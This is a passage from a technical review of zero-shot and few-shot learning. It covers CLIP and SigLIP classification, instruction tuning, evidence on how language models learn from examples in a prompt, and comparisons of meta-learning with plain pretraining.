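Radford and colleagues also measured how many labelled images per class a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image features needed to match CLIP's zero-shot classifier. On average across datasets, it needed four. On ImageNet it needed 16, or 16,000 images in all. Across individual datasets, the number ranged from less than one to 184, with a median of 5.4. A text description can work better than one example because a photograph of a dog on a sofa doesn't settle whether the class is dogs, sofas or living rooms, whereas the word "dog" does. With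 plenty of labelled images the advantage reverses, and on most datasets a fully trained linear classifier beat the zero-shot one by 10 to 25 points.

CLIP is zero-shot in a weaker sense than Lampert and colleagues meant. The team gathered its 400 million training pairs by searching for 500,000 terms, including every entry in WordNet, the dictionary from which ImageNet takes its classes. CLIP used none of ImageNet's labels, but it had probably trained on many captioned pictures of the same things. Later researchers have examined how closely its accuracy on a concept depends on how often the concept appears in such data.

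### Image-text models since CLIP

CLIP's 2021 score is now well behind the leaders. According to *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026), the main improvement in SigLIP, a successor from Google, was to replace the softmax in the loss with a separate yes-or-no decision for each image-caption pair. The loss for a pair then no longer depends on the other captions in the batch, and training is more stable.

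In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) compared SigLIP 2 with other current approaches on 625 ImageNet classes. They had people relabel the images because the original labels contain many errors and give only one answer for pictures that show several things.

| Model | How it classifies | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
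| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 90.1% | 90.0% |
| SigLIP 2 (giant) | Zero-shot, by matching captions | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| DINOv3 with text | Zero-shot, by matching captions | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o | Multimodal language model, prompted | 76.4% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model, prompted | 68.7% | 76.7% |

The 625 classes leave out most of the hard wildlife categories, so these scores aren't directly comparable with CLIP's 76.2% on all 1,000. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer models may do better.

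Correcting the labels narrowed the gap between the zero-shot models and the supervised model, EVA-02, whose accuracy did not improve. On single-object images where the new label contradicts the old one, GPT-4o was right 38.3% of the time and EVA-02 26.8%. A model trained on ImageNet's labels evidently also learns their errors, and part of its lead on the original test comes from reproducing them.

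SigLIP 2 also remains a popular image encoder for language models. Versions of it took the top nine places among the image encoders compared in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026).

More training data improves zero-shot accuracy only up to a point. In *Xray-Visual Models*, Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Meta's image-text models on some 15 billion pairs from Facebook and Instagram, nearly 40 times CLIP's total. One of their large models got 80.0% on ImageNet zero-shot and 87.4% when they trained a linear classifier on its features. The image encoder's features therefore contain information that zero-shot classification by class name does not use.

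Some of that gap comes from the text side. When Mishra and colleagues tripled the depth of the text encoder, zero-shot accuracy rose from 71.2% to 72.1%, while the linear classifier, which doesn't use text, stayed at 83.1%. A text encoder that handles long captions better isn't necessarily better at matching short class names, though. When they used a language model, LLaMA-1b, as the text encoder, the system was better at finding the right picture for a detailed caption (37.1% against 31.1% on one test), but ImageNet accuracy fell from 79.2% to 77.1%.

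### Where descriptions fall short

Zero-shot accuracy varies much more across fine-grained classes, such as species of bird or models of aircraft. *Learning Fine-Grained Visual Classification with Text as Privileged Information via Multimodal Distillation* (2026) compares zero-shot scores with scores after fine-tuning on labelled images, for a large CLIP model and a smaller SigLIP model.

| Model | Birds (CUB) | Dogs | Aircraft | Cars |
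|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 62.0% | 60.7% | 35.3% | 73.3% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 85.4% | 88.3% | 89.9% | 88.5% |
| SigLIP, zero-shot | 71.1% | 76.2% | 21.3% | 95.1% |
| SigLIP, fine-tuned | 81.6% | 86.1% | 87.4% | 96.0% |

Fine-tuning raises SigLIP's score by less than one point on cars and by 66 points on aircraft. A plausible explanation is that people who sell cars online write the make and model under the photograph, whereas few captions distinguish one variant of a Boeing 737 from another. But fine-tuning also changes the image encoder, so we can't attribute the whole gap to poor descriptions.

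Counting is another weak point, although the evidence dates from 2021, when Radford and colleagues found CLIP poor at counting objects in computer-generated scenes, judging the distance to the nearest car and classifying satellite images. Non-experts can count objects and classify satellite images reliably. The training task probably explains some of CLIP's weakness, because the model can usually pick the right caption out of 32,768 without knowing whether an image shows four cups or five. These results cover only CLIP, and newer models may differ.

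The wording of the labels also affects accuracy. "Crane" can be a bird or a machine, and ImageNet has a class for each. "Boxer" in a list of pets is a dog, but a text encoder that gets only the word may place it near athletes. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points on ImageNet by writing "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare label, and another 3.5 by averaging over 80 templates. Developers still use such templates, and those for Meta's *Perception Encoder* (2025) include "a tattoo of a {c}" and "the origami {c}".

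The format of the question matters even more for multimodal language models, so a zero-shot score depends partly on the evaluator's choices. When Kisel and colleagues gave models four options per image, replacing random wrong answers with easily confused ones cut accuracy by 10 to 15%. Qwen3-VL scored 63.9% when it had to choose from a list of all 1,000 classes, and 68.7% when it described the image freely and a program matched its answer to the nearest class name.

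### Following an instruction

Captions can name a class, but they can't easily specify a task such as "summarise this contract and list the deadlines". A language model can take that description directly if it treats the text as an instruction. A model that has only learned to predict the next word may respond to a question with more questions, because web pages often contain lists of questions.

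Instruction tuning trains a model to follow instructions, including for tasks it has no examples of. Developers take many existing datasets, rewrite each example as an instruction followed by the right response, and fine-tune the model on the mixture. One item might ask for a translation and the next might ask whether a film review is positive. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google introduced an early example, FLAN, in 2021. They tested it on kinds of task they had left out of the fine-tuning, so a good score meant the model could follow instructions for a task it had not practised in that form. According to *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), the 137-billion-parameter FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on about 80% of evaluations when neither was given examples.

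Instruction tuning is meta-learning in Thrun and Pratt's sense, with a task description in place of the support set. As with GPT-3's prompts, the model may be learning a new task or recognising one from pretraining. FLAN outperformed GPT-3, but this doesn't show which is happening, because the two models also differ in their pretraining.

Current chat models all descend from this approach. Reasoning models are also rewarded in training for working through a problem at length before they answer. Earlier models needed a prompt to do this, but adding "Let's think step by step" was often enough, without any worked examples.

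### Do reasoning models still gain from examples?

Recent models mostly don't need worked examples to solve mathematics and science problems. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), prompts with eight examples did no better than prompts with none for most models and datasets, and sometimes did worse. Changing the number of examples rarely helped. There were small exceptions, including a slight gain for the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1. The paper's explanation for the overall result is that the examples mainly show the model what format the answer should take.

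Examples can also lower a model's accuracy substantially. *From Harm to Help* (2025) tested reasoning models on AIME 2025, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The examples were relevant to each problem and included full reasoning. One example lowered AIME accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, accuracy fell by 1 to 5% with one example and 4 to 8% with three. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the smallest drop there is about two problems and the largest is about ten. Unfamiliar style can't explain the drops, since some of the models had trained on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, the model that wrote the examples.

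Whether examples help also depends on the model's size and which examples are chosen. *GRAD* (2025) trained a model to generate examples suited to each question. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gained substantially from these examples on questions similar to the generator's training data. On less similar questions, smaller models did better without examples.

These results come from problems that the instruction specifies completely. A competition problem contains everything the solver needs, and a strong model has trained on thousands like it. Examples help more when they contain information the instruction leaves out.

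*Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) tested how well models could estimate a patient's risk of dementia from their records. It measured this by ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the disease above a random one who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Prompts without examples averaged 0.552, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised that only to 0.563. Worked examples raised it to 0.648, which is still weak. In a closer analysis of one model, the examples also changed which evidence it used. It cited neurological signs or delirium in 80% of cases with examples and 13% without.

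Examples help most clearly on a puzzle in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026). Names of fruit label the points of a graph, and the model must name the fruit two steps to the right. The researchers gave three recent commercial models 0, 2, 8 or 32 examples and capped answers at 16 tokens to prevent written reasoning. Accuracy rose substantially with more examples, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% at 32. The models did clearly worse when the researchers shuffled the sequence of fruit that conveys the layout, so the examples were helping them use the layout, not just rule out wrong answers.

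## How do language models learn from examples in a prompt?

A prompt can define a task without any instruction. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, test models on prompts in this format:

```
The train was late and freezing -> bar
We laughed all the way home -> foo
My new boots leak -> bar
The cake came out perfectly -> foo
The garden looks wonderful today ->
```

Given a dozen such examples, a base model (one with pretraining only) usually continues with "foo". Nothing in its pretraining linked "foo" to good news, so the model must get that link from the prompt.

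The model turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, its hidden state, and updates these lists layer by layer. Several attention heads in each layer move information between tokens. At the last arrow in the prompt, where the model predicts the next word, each head computes a query from the hidden state and compares it with a key at every earlier position. A softmax turns the similarities into attention weights, and the head uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values at those positions. The matrices that produce the queries, keys and values are parameters, which are the same for every prompt, but the attention weights depend on the prompt. The examples can therefore change the hidden state at the last arrow, and so the predicted word, without the loss, gradient and parameter update that training requires. Because the parameters don't change, the model doesn't retain the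 examples for the next prompt.

In-context learning became a practical method with GPT-3. GPT-2 had shown signs of it but scored only 4% on one set of factual questions. Brown and colleagues found that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often grew with the size of the model, so larger models seemed to benefit more from the same examples. GPT-3's ability to learn from examples emerged from training to predict text, though OpenAI had not trained it for that ability. Braccaioli and colleagues consider this a fundamental difference from meta-learning.

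Brown and colleagues described a spectrum between recognising a task and learning one. It runs from a task the model has already practised, through the same task in an unfamiliar format, to a skill learned from scratch. They guessed that GPT-3's place on this spectrum varied by task. It must have learned translation in pretraining, but it may well have learned to use a made-up word from the prompt.

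### Inferring which task is meant

One account treats the examples as evidence about which familiar task the user wants. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that a document usually sticks to one subject and one format. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer these hidden properties, which they call the document's concept. A biography, for instance, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. If the prompt reads "Albert Einstein was German", then "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then "Marie Curie was", the same inference leads GPT-3 to "Polish". In symbols:

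p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over all concepts, and the examples affect the prediction through the last factor. Suppose that "was" introduces an occupation 80% of the time and a nationality 20% of the time, and that each example is ten times as probable if the concept is nationality as if it is occupation. One example moves the odds of nationality from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of 0.71. A second moves them to 100:4, or 0.96. Each example multiplies the odds by ten, which would explain why a few examples are often enough.

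Prompts differ from real biographies, though, which rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so a prompt is an improbable document under every concept. Xie and colleagues proved that the inference still works if each example provides more information about the concept than is lost through the odd jumps between examples. Longer examples should help because they provide more information without increasing that loss.

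They tested this on GINC, a small artificial dataset in which each document comes from one of several random text generators. Transformers and older recurrent networks both learned in context after training on it, and accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning depended on the hidden concepts, as the theory predicts. But larger models were more accurate in context even when their pretraining loss was the same, which the theory can't explain, since it covers only the data and assumes the model fits them perfectly.

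The theory also assumes that the prompt's concept appeared in pretraining, so it explains only how a model recognizes concepts it already knows. Bayes' rule multiplies the evidence by a prior, so no number of examples can raise a prior of zero. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) accepts this but argues that a model may still do a task that was not in pretraining by chaining together subtasks it knows. For example, a model that had never met "translate into French and reverse the word order" could translate the text and then reverse the words.

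### Running a learning algorithm

Another explanation is that the network fits a rule to the examples, much as ordinary training would. The evidence comes mainly from linear regression, where researchers can compute the best possible answer and compare it with the network's.

Shivam Garg and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer from scratch on prompts made of input-output pairs. Every prompt used a new random linear function, so memorising functions did not help. On unseen functions, the transformer predicted about as accurately as least squares, the standard method for fitting linear functions.

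Johannes von Oswald and colleagues (2022) proposed a mechanism. They showed that one attention layer, simplified by removing the softmax, can carry out a step of gradient descent. Suppose the prompt gives two examples, (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → 3, and asks for the output at (1, 2). The rule behind them is 2a + 3b, so the right answer is 8. Gradient descent starts with weights of zero, and a step of size 0.5 on half the squared error moves them to:

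0.5 × [2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1)] = (1, 1.5)

The prediction at (1, 2) is then 1 × 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4. An attention head can get the same number without computing the weights. It uses (1, 2) as the query and the example inputs as keys, which gives similarities of 1 and 2. It uses half of each example output, 1 and 1.5, as values. Multiplying each value by its similarity and adding the results gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4 again. Another layer can take another step, which brings the prediction to 6, and more layers can bring it closer to 8. When von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers on regression problems, the trained networks closely matched this construction.

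Others have tried to extend the result. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) argues that attention in GPT models has the same mathematical form, and reports that in-context learning resembles fine-tuning in several ways on real tasks. *From Few-Shot Learning to Data-Efficient Intelligence* (Wang, 2026) summarises a proof that transformers can represent the algorithms of classical meta-learners. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves that adapting parameters and adapting through context both amount to the same statistical method, kernel ridge regression. The proof requires squared loss, a linear output layer and fixed features.

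These proofs show what a transformer could compute, but a model pretrained on ordinary text may not compute it. Gao and Gao examined the inner workings of such models and found a lookup, with no step that resembled a gradient update.

The gradient descent and lookup accounts are similar. In the example above, the first step of gradient descent gives a prediction that is a sum of the example outputs, each weighted by how similar its input is to the query. A matching network classifies images using a weighted sum of the same form. The accounts differ only at later steps, where gradient descent corrects its remaining errors and a single lookup does not.

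### Induction heads, function vectors and a full circuit

The best-understood component is the induction head, which continues repeated patterns and was described by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic in 2022. If a text mentions "Mrs Adeyemi" and later reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head raises the probability of "Adeyemi". It relies on a head in an earlier layer that marks each token with the token before it, so "Adeyemi" carries the mark "after Mrs". At the second "Mrs", the induction head finds the token with that mark and copies it. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly during training, at about the time that models suddenly get better at using earlier text. For large models, the evidence that the heads cause this improvement is mostly correlational.

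An induction head that matches identical words can't solve the foo/bar prompt, because the last sentence repeats none of the earlier ones. Some part of the model has to represent the task more abstractly. Eric Todd and colleagues (2023) found a possible representation in the outputs of a few heads at the end of the prompt. They averaged these outputs over many prompts for one task, such as giving a word's opposite, and called the result a function vector. When they added this vector to the model's hidden state while it processed a prompt with no examples, the model gave opposites.

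Gao and Gao traced how three base models of three to four billion parameters process foo/bar prompts. About twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence, pleasant or unpleasant, into the hidden state of the label that follows. Each label position then works like a dictionary entry, with the class as its key and "foo" or "bar" as its value. At the last arrow, other heads compute the class of the new sentence. About ninety heads in the upper layers compare this class with the keys and copy the matching labels, so they behave like induction heads that match meanings instead of words.

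Gao and Gao tested each step by intervening on it. When they disabled twenty of the roughly ninety matching heads in Qwen3-4B, the odds of the right label against the wrong one fell by about half. Disabling twenty random heads from the same layers made almost no difference. They also found about two dozen heads that suppress the most recent label. Disabling those roughly quadrupled the odds of the right label but biased the model towards whichever label came last.

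The lookup also depends on a repeated label. Early heads detect whether any label has appeared twice, and if none has, the matching heads put most of their attention on the start of the prompt and copy nothing useful. With one example per class, the model gave the right label only about 20% of the time. This makes sense for a model of ordinary text, where most arrows don't introduce a labelling task. The account covers only two labels, short sentences and at most twelve examples, and longer or more open-ended tasks may work differently.

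### What the training data must contain

Training a model to predict text doesn't always produce in-context learning. Stephanie Chan and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on sequences of handwritten characters and their labels, which let them control the data's properties. In-context learning appeared when the data was bursty, meaning that a class that appeared once in a sequence tended to appear there again. It was also stronger when there were many classes, most of them rare. Ordinary language has both properties. For example, a surname may appear many times in one news story but in very few others.

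Both properties make the context more useful for predicting labels. If a model sees the same few classes constantly, it can store their labels in its parameters and ignore the rest of the sequence. With thousands of rare classes, storing each label is slow, and the label often appears a few tokens earlier. Chan and colleagues found that the two strategies tended to trade off, but one model could use both when class frequencies roughly followed the distribution of word frequencies, with a few very common items and a long tail of rare ones.

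Allan Raventós and colleagues (2023) found a related threshold in linear regression. They pretrained transformers on a fixed set of regression tasks and varied the number of tasks in the set, which they call task diversity. Transformers pretrained on few tasks behaved as if every new problem were from the set, so they did badly on other tasks. Above a certain number of tasks, they used a general method that also worked on tasks outside the set.

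The switch in Gao and Gao's circuit also depends on the training data. When they trained small transformers from scratch on a similar labelling task, the switch appeared only if the data penalised copying a label that had not repeated. Without that penalty, the transformers always copied labels.

### Does the model learn the task or recognise it?

To test how language models use examples in a prompt, Sewon Min and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels with random ones, so that a positive film review might be labelled "negative". This barely reduced accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks across 12 models, including GPT-3. Other features of the examples mattered more, such as the possible labels and what the inputs looked like. This suggests that the examples helped the models recognise tasks they could already do.

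In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped every label in the prompt's examples, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and negative reviews "positive". A model that learns from the examples should then give flipped answers. Small models mostly kept answering by the ordinary meaning of the words, and only large ones followed the examples.

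Gao and Gao repeated this comparison within the Qwen3 family of models and measured how strongly each model preferred the label that the examples called for. Their measure, the margin, is the natural logarithm of the odds of that label against the other, so 0 means no preference. They compared ordinary and flipped prompts to separate the part of the margin that follows the examples from the part that follows the meaning of the label words.

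| Parameters | Margin, ordinary labels | Margin, flipped labels | Part from the examples | Part from word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

With ordinary labels the two parts add up, and with flipped labels they oppose each other. Both grow with model size, but the part from the examples grows faster. On flipped prompts, the two parts cancel almost exactly in the smallest model, so it favours neither label, while the 8-billion-parameter model favours the flipped label by nearly three to one.

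These figures also suggest why random labels do so little harm. Random labels push the model toward both answers, so their effects should roughly cancel, leaving only the part of the margin that comes from word meaning. For the 4-billion-parameter model, that would cut the margin from 5.40 to about 2.5. The true label would still be about twelve times as likely as the other, so accuracy would hardly change even though the model had been using the labels. Gao and Gao did not test random labels, so this is an inference from their numbers. If it holds, the results of Min and of Wei don't conflict, and the random-label test is weak evidence that a model ignores labels.

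Made-up labels such as "foo" are a cleaner test of whether a model learns from the examples, because their meaning gives no clue to the answer. Jane Pan and colleagues (2023) separated task recognition, which models can still do when the example labels are random, from task learning, which they need when the labels are arbitrary symbols. They found that small models recognised tasks about as well as large ones, while task learning improved with size.

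Even with made-up labels, the model doesn't learn everything from the prompt. Gao and Gao found that the models never learned some rules, such as whether a word has an even number of letters or what its third letter is, however many examples the prompt contained. The models had no usable representation of these properties at the point where the lookup needs one. When the researchers wrote the missing class into the label positions by hand, accuracy rose from 50%, which is chance, to 71%. So the prompt can teach these models to link a category such as "pleasant or unpleasant" to new labels such as "foo" and "bar", but the category has to come from pretraining.

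All these tests measure a finished model once. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, instead tested models throughout pretraining, using OLMo3 and Apertus, whose developers publish intermediate versions. On eight sentiment and topic datasets with flipped labels, the models repeatedly switched between following the examples and following the labels' ordinary meaning. Larger models followed the examples more often, in line with Wei's result, but they also switched back and forth.

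The most dramatic swing came on a different test, which sets a visible pattern against the task itself. The examples are sums whose answers happen to run 1, 2, 3 and so on:

```
9 - 8 = 1
5 - 3 = 2
7 - 4 = 3
20 - 12 =
```

When the example answers in a prompt form a pattern, a model can continue the pattern or solve the new problem. In one subtraction test, continuing the pattern gives 4 and subtracting gives 8. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% at 2.19 trillion and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. The drop and recovery took 40 billion tokens, less than 2% of the training up to that point. The model had switched to copying the pattern. It could probably still subtract, since the arithmetic is trivial.

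Wen and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for the swings. Scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady, so the model had not become worse in general. The swings also appeared in the probabilities of the answers, so they were not an artefact of scoring each answer as right or wrong. A single further training step changed almost nothing, and averaging five successive versions of the model reduced the swings without removing them. The researchers suggest that simple copying circuits and more general ones compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determines which dominate.

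The swings are mostly task-specific. Across versions of OLMo3, flipped-label scores on two film-review datasets had a correlation of only 0.43, and sentiment scores were almost unrelated to topic scores. A flipped-label result for one version of one model on one dataset is therefore weak evidence about that model, and even weaker evidence about language models in general. The same caution applies to the earlier studies, although the effect of model size has now appeared in several model families.

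### How one model can do both

Recent theory treats recognising a known task and learning a new one as two solutions that the same network can reach, depending on its training data. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) illustrates this with dice. Each training sequence is a series of rolls from one biased die, taken from a fixed collection, and the model has to predict the next roll. It can memorise the collection and infer which die produced the rolls, or it can estimate the probabilities by counting. After 12 rolls with 5 sixes from a die outside the collection, the best estimate of the chance that the next roll is a six is (5 + 1)/(12 + 6), or one in three, which adds one imaginary roll of each face to the tally.

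Yan and colleagues found both methods in a single small transformer. For dice from the training collection, the hidden state was a blend of stored vectors, one per die, with weights close to the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns. This is the inference that Xie and colleagues described. For new dice, the transformer tracked the counts in a nearly separate set of directions in its hidden state. These directions appeared only when the training collection was diverse enough.

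Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, worked out how much data each method takes. Let K be the number of faces, D the number of dice and T the number of rolls in a sequence. Memorising the collection means estimating about D × K numbers, so it needs roughly DK/T training sequences. The counting rule is the same for every die, and the number of sequences it needs is about:

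K² / (2TG)

The number of sequences needed to learn the counting rule depends on G, the rule's improvement over uniform guessing, but not on D, the number of dice. With 32 faces, 512 dice and 128 rolls per sequence, memorising the dice takes about 128 sequences. G is roughly 0.23, so learning to count takes fewer than 20. With only 16 dice, memorising would take about 4 sequences, so the model would not be expected to learn to count first.

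Trained transformers followed these predictions closely. With 512 dice, a transformer first improved on familiar and unfamiliar dice alike. With more data, it kept improving on the familiar dice but got worse on the unfamiliar ones. In-context learning of new tasks was a temporary phase before the model memorised its training tasks. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that this loss is inevitable as the corpus grows, unless something limits the model or its training.

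One such limit is the network's size. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer on sequences in which each item depends on the one before. The network memorised the training tasks when there were few of them. With more tasks, it learned a general rule based on an induction head but later switched to memorising. Above a second, higher threshold in the number of tasks, it appeared to keep the general rule indefinitely. Their evidence suggests that the network was too small to memorise that many tasks.

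Language models probably fall in between, since their pretraining text has a few very common tasks and a vast number of rare ones. The most efficient way to predict such text would be to store the common tasks and work out the rare ones from context, which matches the mixture Chan and colleagues saw with characters. A single model would then have translation and "foo" at opposite ends of Brown's spectrum.

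The theory is less able to explain the swings that Wen and colleagues reported, because it predicts a single switch from the general method to the memorised one, with no return. The toy models train on one unchanging kind of data. To test the effect of changing the mix, Wen and colleagues continued pretraining an intermediate version of OLMo3 on text that, in the original run, had pushed the model towards either copying patterns or doing the arithmetic. On the subtraction test, each selection kept the model steadily on the intended behaviour, while randomly chosen text left it swinging between the two.

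## How many examples do these methods need, and which needs the fewest?

The most accurate method with one labelled example per class may not be the most accurate with fifty, and some methods stop improving after the first handful. A single benchmark score doesn't show this, but a learning curve does, because it plots accuracy against the number of labelled examples from the new task. For both images and language, earlier training mostly determines a method's initial accuracy, and the freedom to change the model's parameters mostly determines how much it improves with more examples.

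### Images: plain pretraining catches up

In 2017, the leading methods on miniImageNet were prototypical networks and MAML. Both scored about 49% with one example per class. With five, prototypical networks scored 68% and MAML 63%. The obvious alternative was plain pretraining, which meant training an ordinary classifier on all 64 training classes, freezing the network, and fitting a new final layer to the support set. The published five-shot score for a baseline of this kind was only 51.0%, so training on episodes looked worth the extra effort.

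In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (2019), Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that researchers had badly underestimated the baseline. Earlier versions were trained without data augmentation, the routine practice of training on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of each image. In their runs, augmentation raised the baseline's five-shot accuracy from 54.5% to 62.5%, matching MAML in the same code. They also tried a version whose final layer compares images by cosine similarity.

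| Method | miniImageNet, 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-shot | Trained on miniImageNet, tested on birds, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pretraining, linear layer | 42.1% | 62.5% | 65.6% |
| Plain pretraining, cosine layer | 48.2% | 66.4% | 62.0% |
| Prototypical network | 44.4% | 64.2% | 62.0% |
| Relation network (learns its own distance measure) | 49.3% | 66.6% | 57.7% |
| MAML | 46.5% | 62.7% | 51.3% |

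The prototypical network scores lower here than in the original paper, partly because Chen and colleagues trained every method on five-class episodes. When they trained it on the larger episodes that Snell and colleagues used, it scored 47.7% and 66.7%.

The last column comes from a deeper network, so it isn't comparable with the other two, but it is closer to real use, since someone who needs a bird classifier may have only general photographs to train on. In that column the simplest method was the most accurate and MAML the least. MAML's accuracy improved significantly when Chen and colleagues let it take 100 gradient steps on the support set, as many as the baseline's new layer gets. MAML is designed to adapt in a few steps, which isn't enough when the new task is unlike the ones it trained on.

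Others soon reported the same thing. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, beat the best few-shot methods of the time by fitting a linear classifier to a frozen embedding. *Comparing Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches on a Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark* (2021) then combined Meta-Dataset, a collection of image datasets favoured by meta-learning researchers, with VTAB, a benchmark favoured by transfer learning researchers that includes tasks such as counting objects in computer-generated scenes. On Meta-Dataset, the best meta-learner scored 71.6% and a plain pretrained network called BiT scored 71.5%. On VTAB, BiT scored 64.3% and the meta-learner 50.5%. *Memory Efficient Meta-Learning with Large Images* (2021) introduced a meta-learner that beat both on Meta-Dataset with 73.9%, but it reached only 51.4% on VTAB.

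### Separating the training from the adapting

All these comparisons are between methods that differ in network, training data and classifier at once. In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2023) varied the trained network and the adaptation method separately. They tested every combination of 25 trained networks and eight ways of adapting to a new task, using 5-way 5-shot tasks from nine datasets. The table shows results for five of the networks.

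| How the network was trained | Nearest class average | Fine-tuning the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypical episodes, miniImageNet | 63.7% | 74.2% |
| Ordinary classifier, miniImageNet | 67.0% | 74.9% |
| Prototypical episodes, ImageNet | 68.4% | 78.4% |
| Ordinary classifier, ImageNet | 79.0% | 84.9% |
| CLIP, 400 million image-text pairs | 83.0% | 90.3% |

Luo and colleagues found that the networks ranked in the same order, within the margin of error, whichever adaptation method they used. The ranking of the methods also held across networks. This undercuts the main argument for training on episodes, that a system should train the way it will be tested. A network trained on prototypical episodes scored ten points higher with full fine-tuning than with the classifier used in its training.

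The table is also the clearest evidence on which method needs the fewest examples. With the same 25 labelled images per task, accuracy ranges from 64% to 90%, and the networks trained beforehand on more data mostly score highest. Some of that gain comes from network size, since Luo and colleagues used larger networks with the larger datasets.

In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues trained on varying portions of ImageNet. Adding images of the same classes soon stopped helping, but adding classes kept reducing the error, which followed a power law: each doubling of the number of classes cut it by a constant factor. A labelling budget would therefore be better spent on new kinds of object than on more pictures of the same ones. On two datasets, the handwritten characters of Omniglot and the skin lesions of ISIC, the error fell and then rose again as the ImageNet portion grew. Luo and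 colleagues attribute this to a growing mismatch between what the network had learned and what those tasks require.

### How the image curves bend

Some curves of error against the number of examples of the new task also follow a power law. Going from one example per class to five cut the error of the original prototypical networks on miniImageNet from 50.6% to 31.8%, a factor of 1.6. If each further fivefold increase cut the error by the same factor, it would be 20% with 25 examples per class and under 13% with 125.

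The trend probably wouldn't continue with more examples. Luo and colleagues found that methods which classify by comparing a query with the support images do well with one or five examples per class, but then improve more slowly than the power law predicts. Full fine-tuning and logistic regression on frozen features both kept following the power law. The logistic regression result surprised them because they had expected a linear classifier to stop improving.

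Full fine-tuning also did best with a single example per class, where it had been expected to overfit. Luo and colleagues attribute its bad reputation to earlier comparisons that used it with weaker networks and with one learning rate throughout, although the pretrained layers need a much smaller rate than the new final layer. Its lead is small when there are only a few support images and they resemble the training data. The lead grows with the total number of support images and with the difference between the old and new tasks. That explains why researchers who tested on miniImageNet, with 5 or 25 support images, tended to keep the network frozen, while those who tested on Meta-Dataset, with several hundred, adopted fine-tuning.

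### What remains of the case for meta-learning

The best recent defence of meta-learning is that these contests were unfair. Guan and colleagues point out that ordinary training uses more label information. To label a miniImageNet picture for it, a person must choose among 64 classes, which supplies log₂ 64 = 6 bits. An episode needs only a choice among five, or 2.3 bits. Guan and colleagues therefore give both sides the same information budget H. Spread over m images from C classes, it yields this many correct labels:

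m′ = (m / C) · exp(H / m)

H is in natural units here, so a five-way choice for every image means H = m ln 5. With miniImageNet's 38,400 training images, the ordinary classifier gets 38,400 / 64 × 5 = 3,000 correct labels. Under this rule, Guan and colleagues prove a smaller upper bound on the error of meta-learning than on that of ordinary training, provided the episodes are small and there are many classes. A smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error, but meta-learning also did better in their experiments. On images of 3D objects from the ModelNet40 collection, MAML's accuracy was 52.5% with one example per class, against 48.1% for ordinary training, and 59.5% against 56.3% with five.

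The weak point is that Guan and colleagues' rule spreads the ordinary classifier's label information over every image, which leaves most of its labels wrong. A choice among five classes for every image carries as much information as a choice among all 64 for about 14,900 images. An annotator limited to that much information could label those 14,900 images correctly and leave out the rest. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that this would reduce accuracy only slightly, since extra images per class stop helping early.

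The paper's result on wrong labels is more convincing, and it doesn't depend on the budget argument. On miniImageNet with one example per class, ordinary training and MAML scored about the same when all the training labels were correct (47.0% and 46.8%). With 30% of the labels wrong, ordinary training fell to 29.7% and MAML only to 37.5%. In MAML, the errors mostly disturbed the final layer, which each task relearns anyway. This could matter for training on labels scraped from the web.

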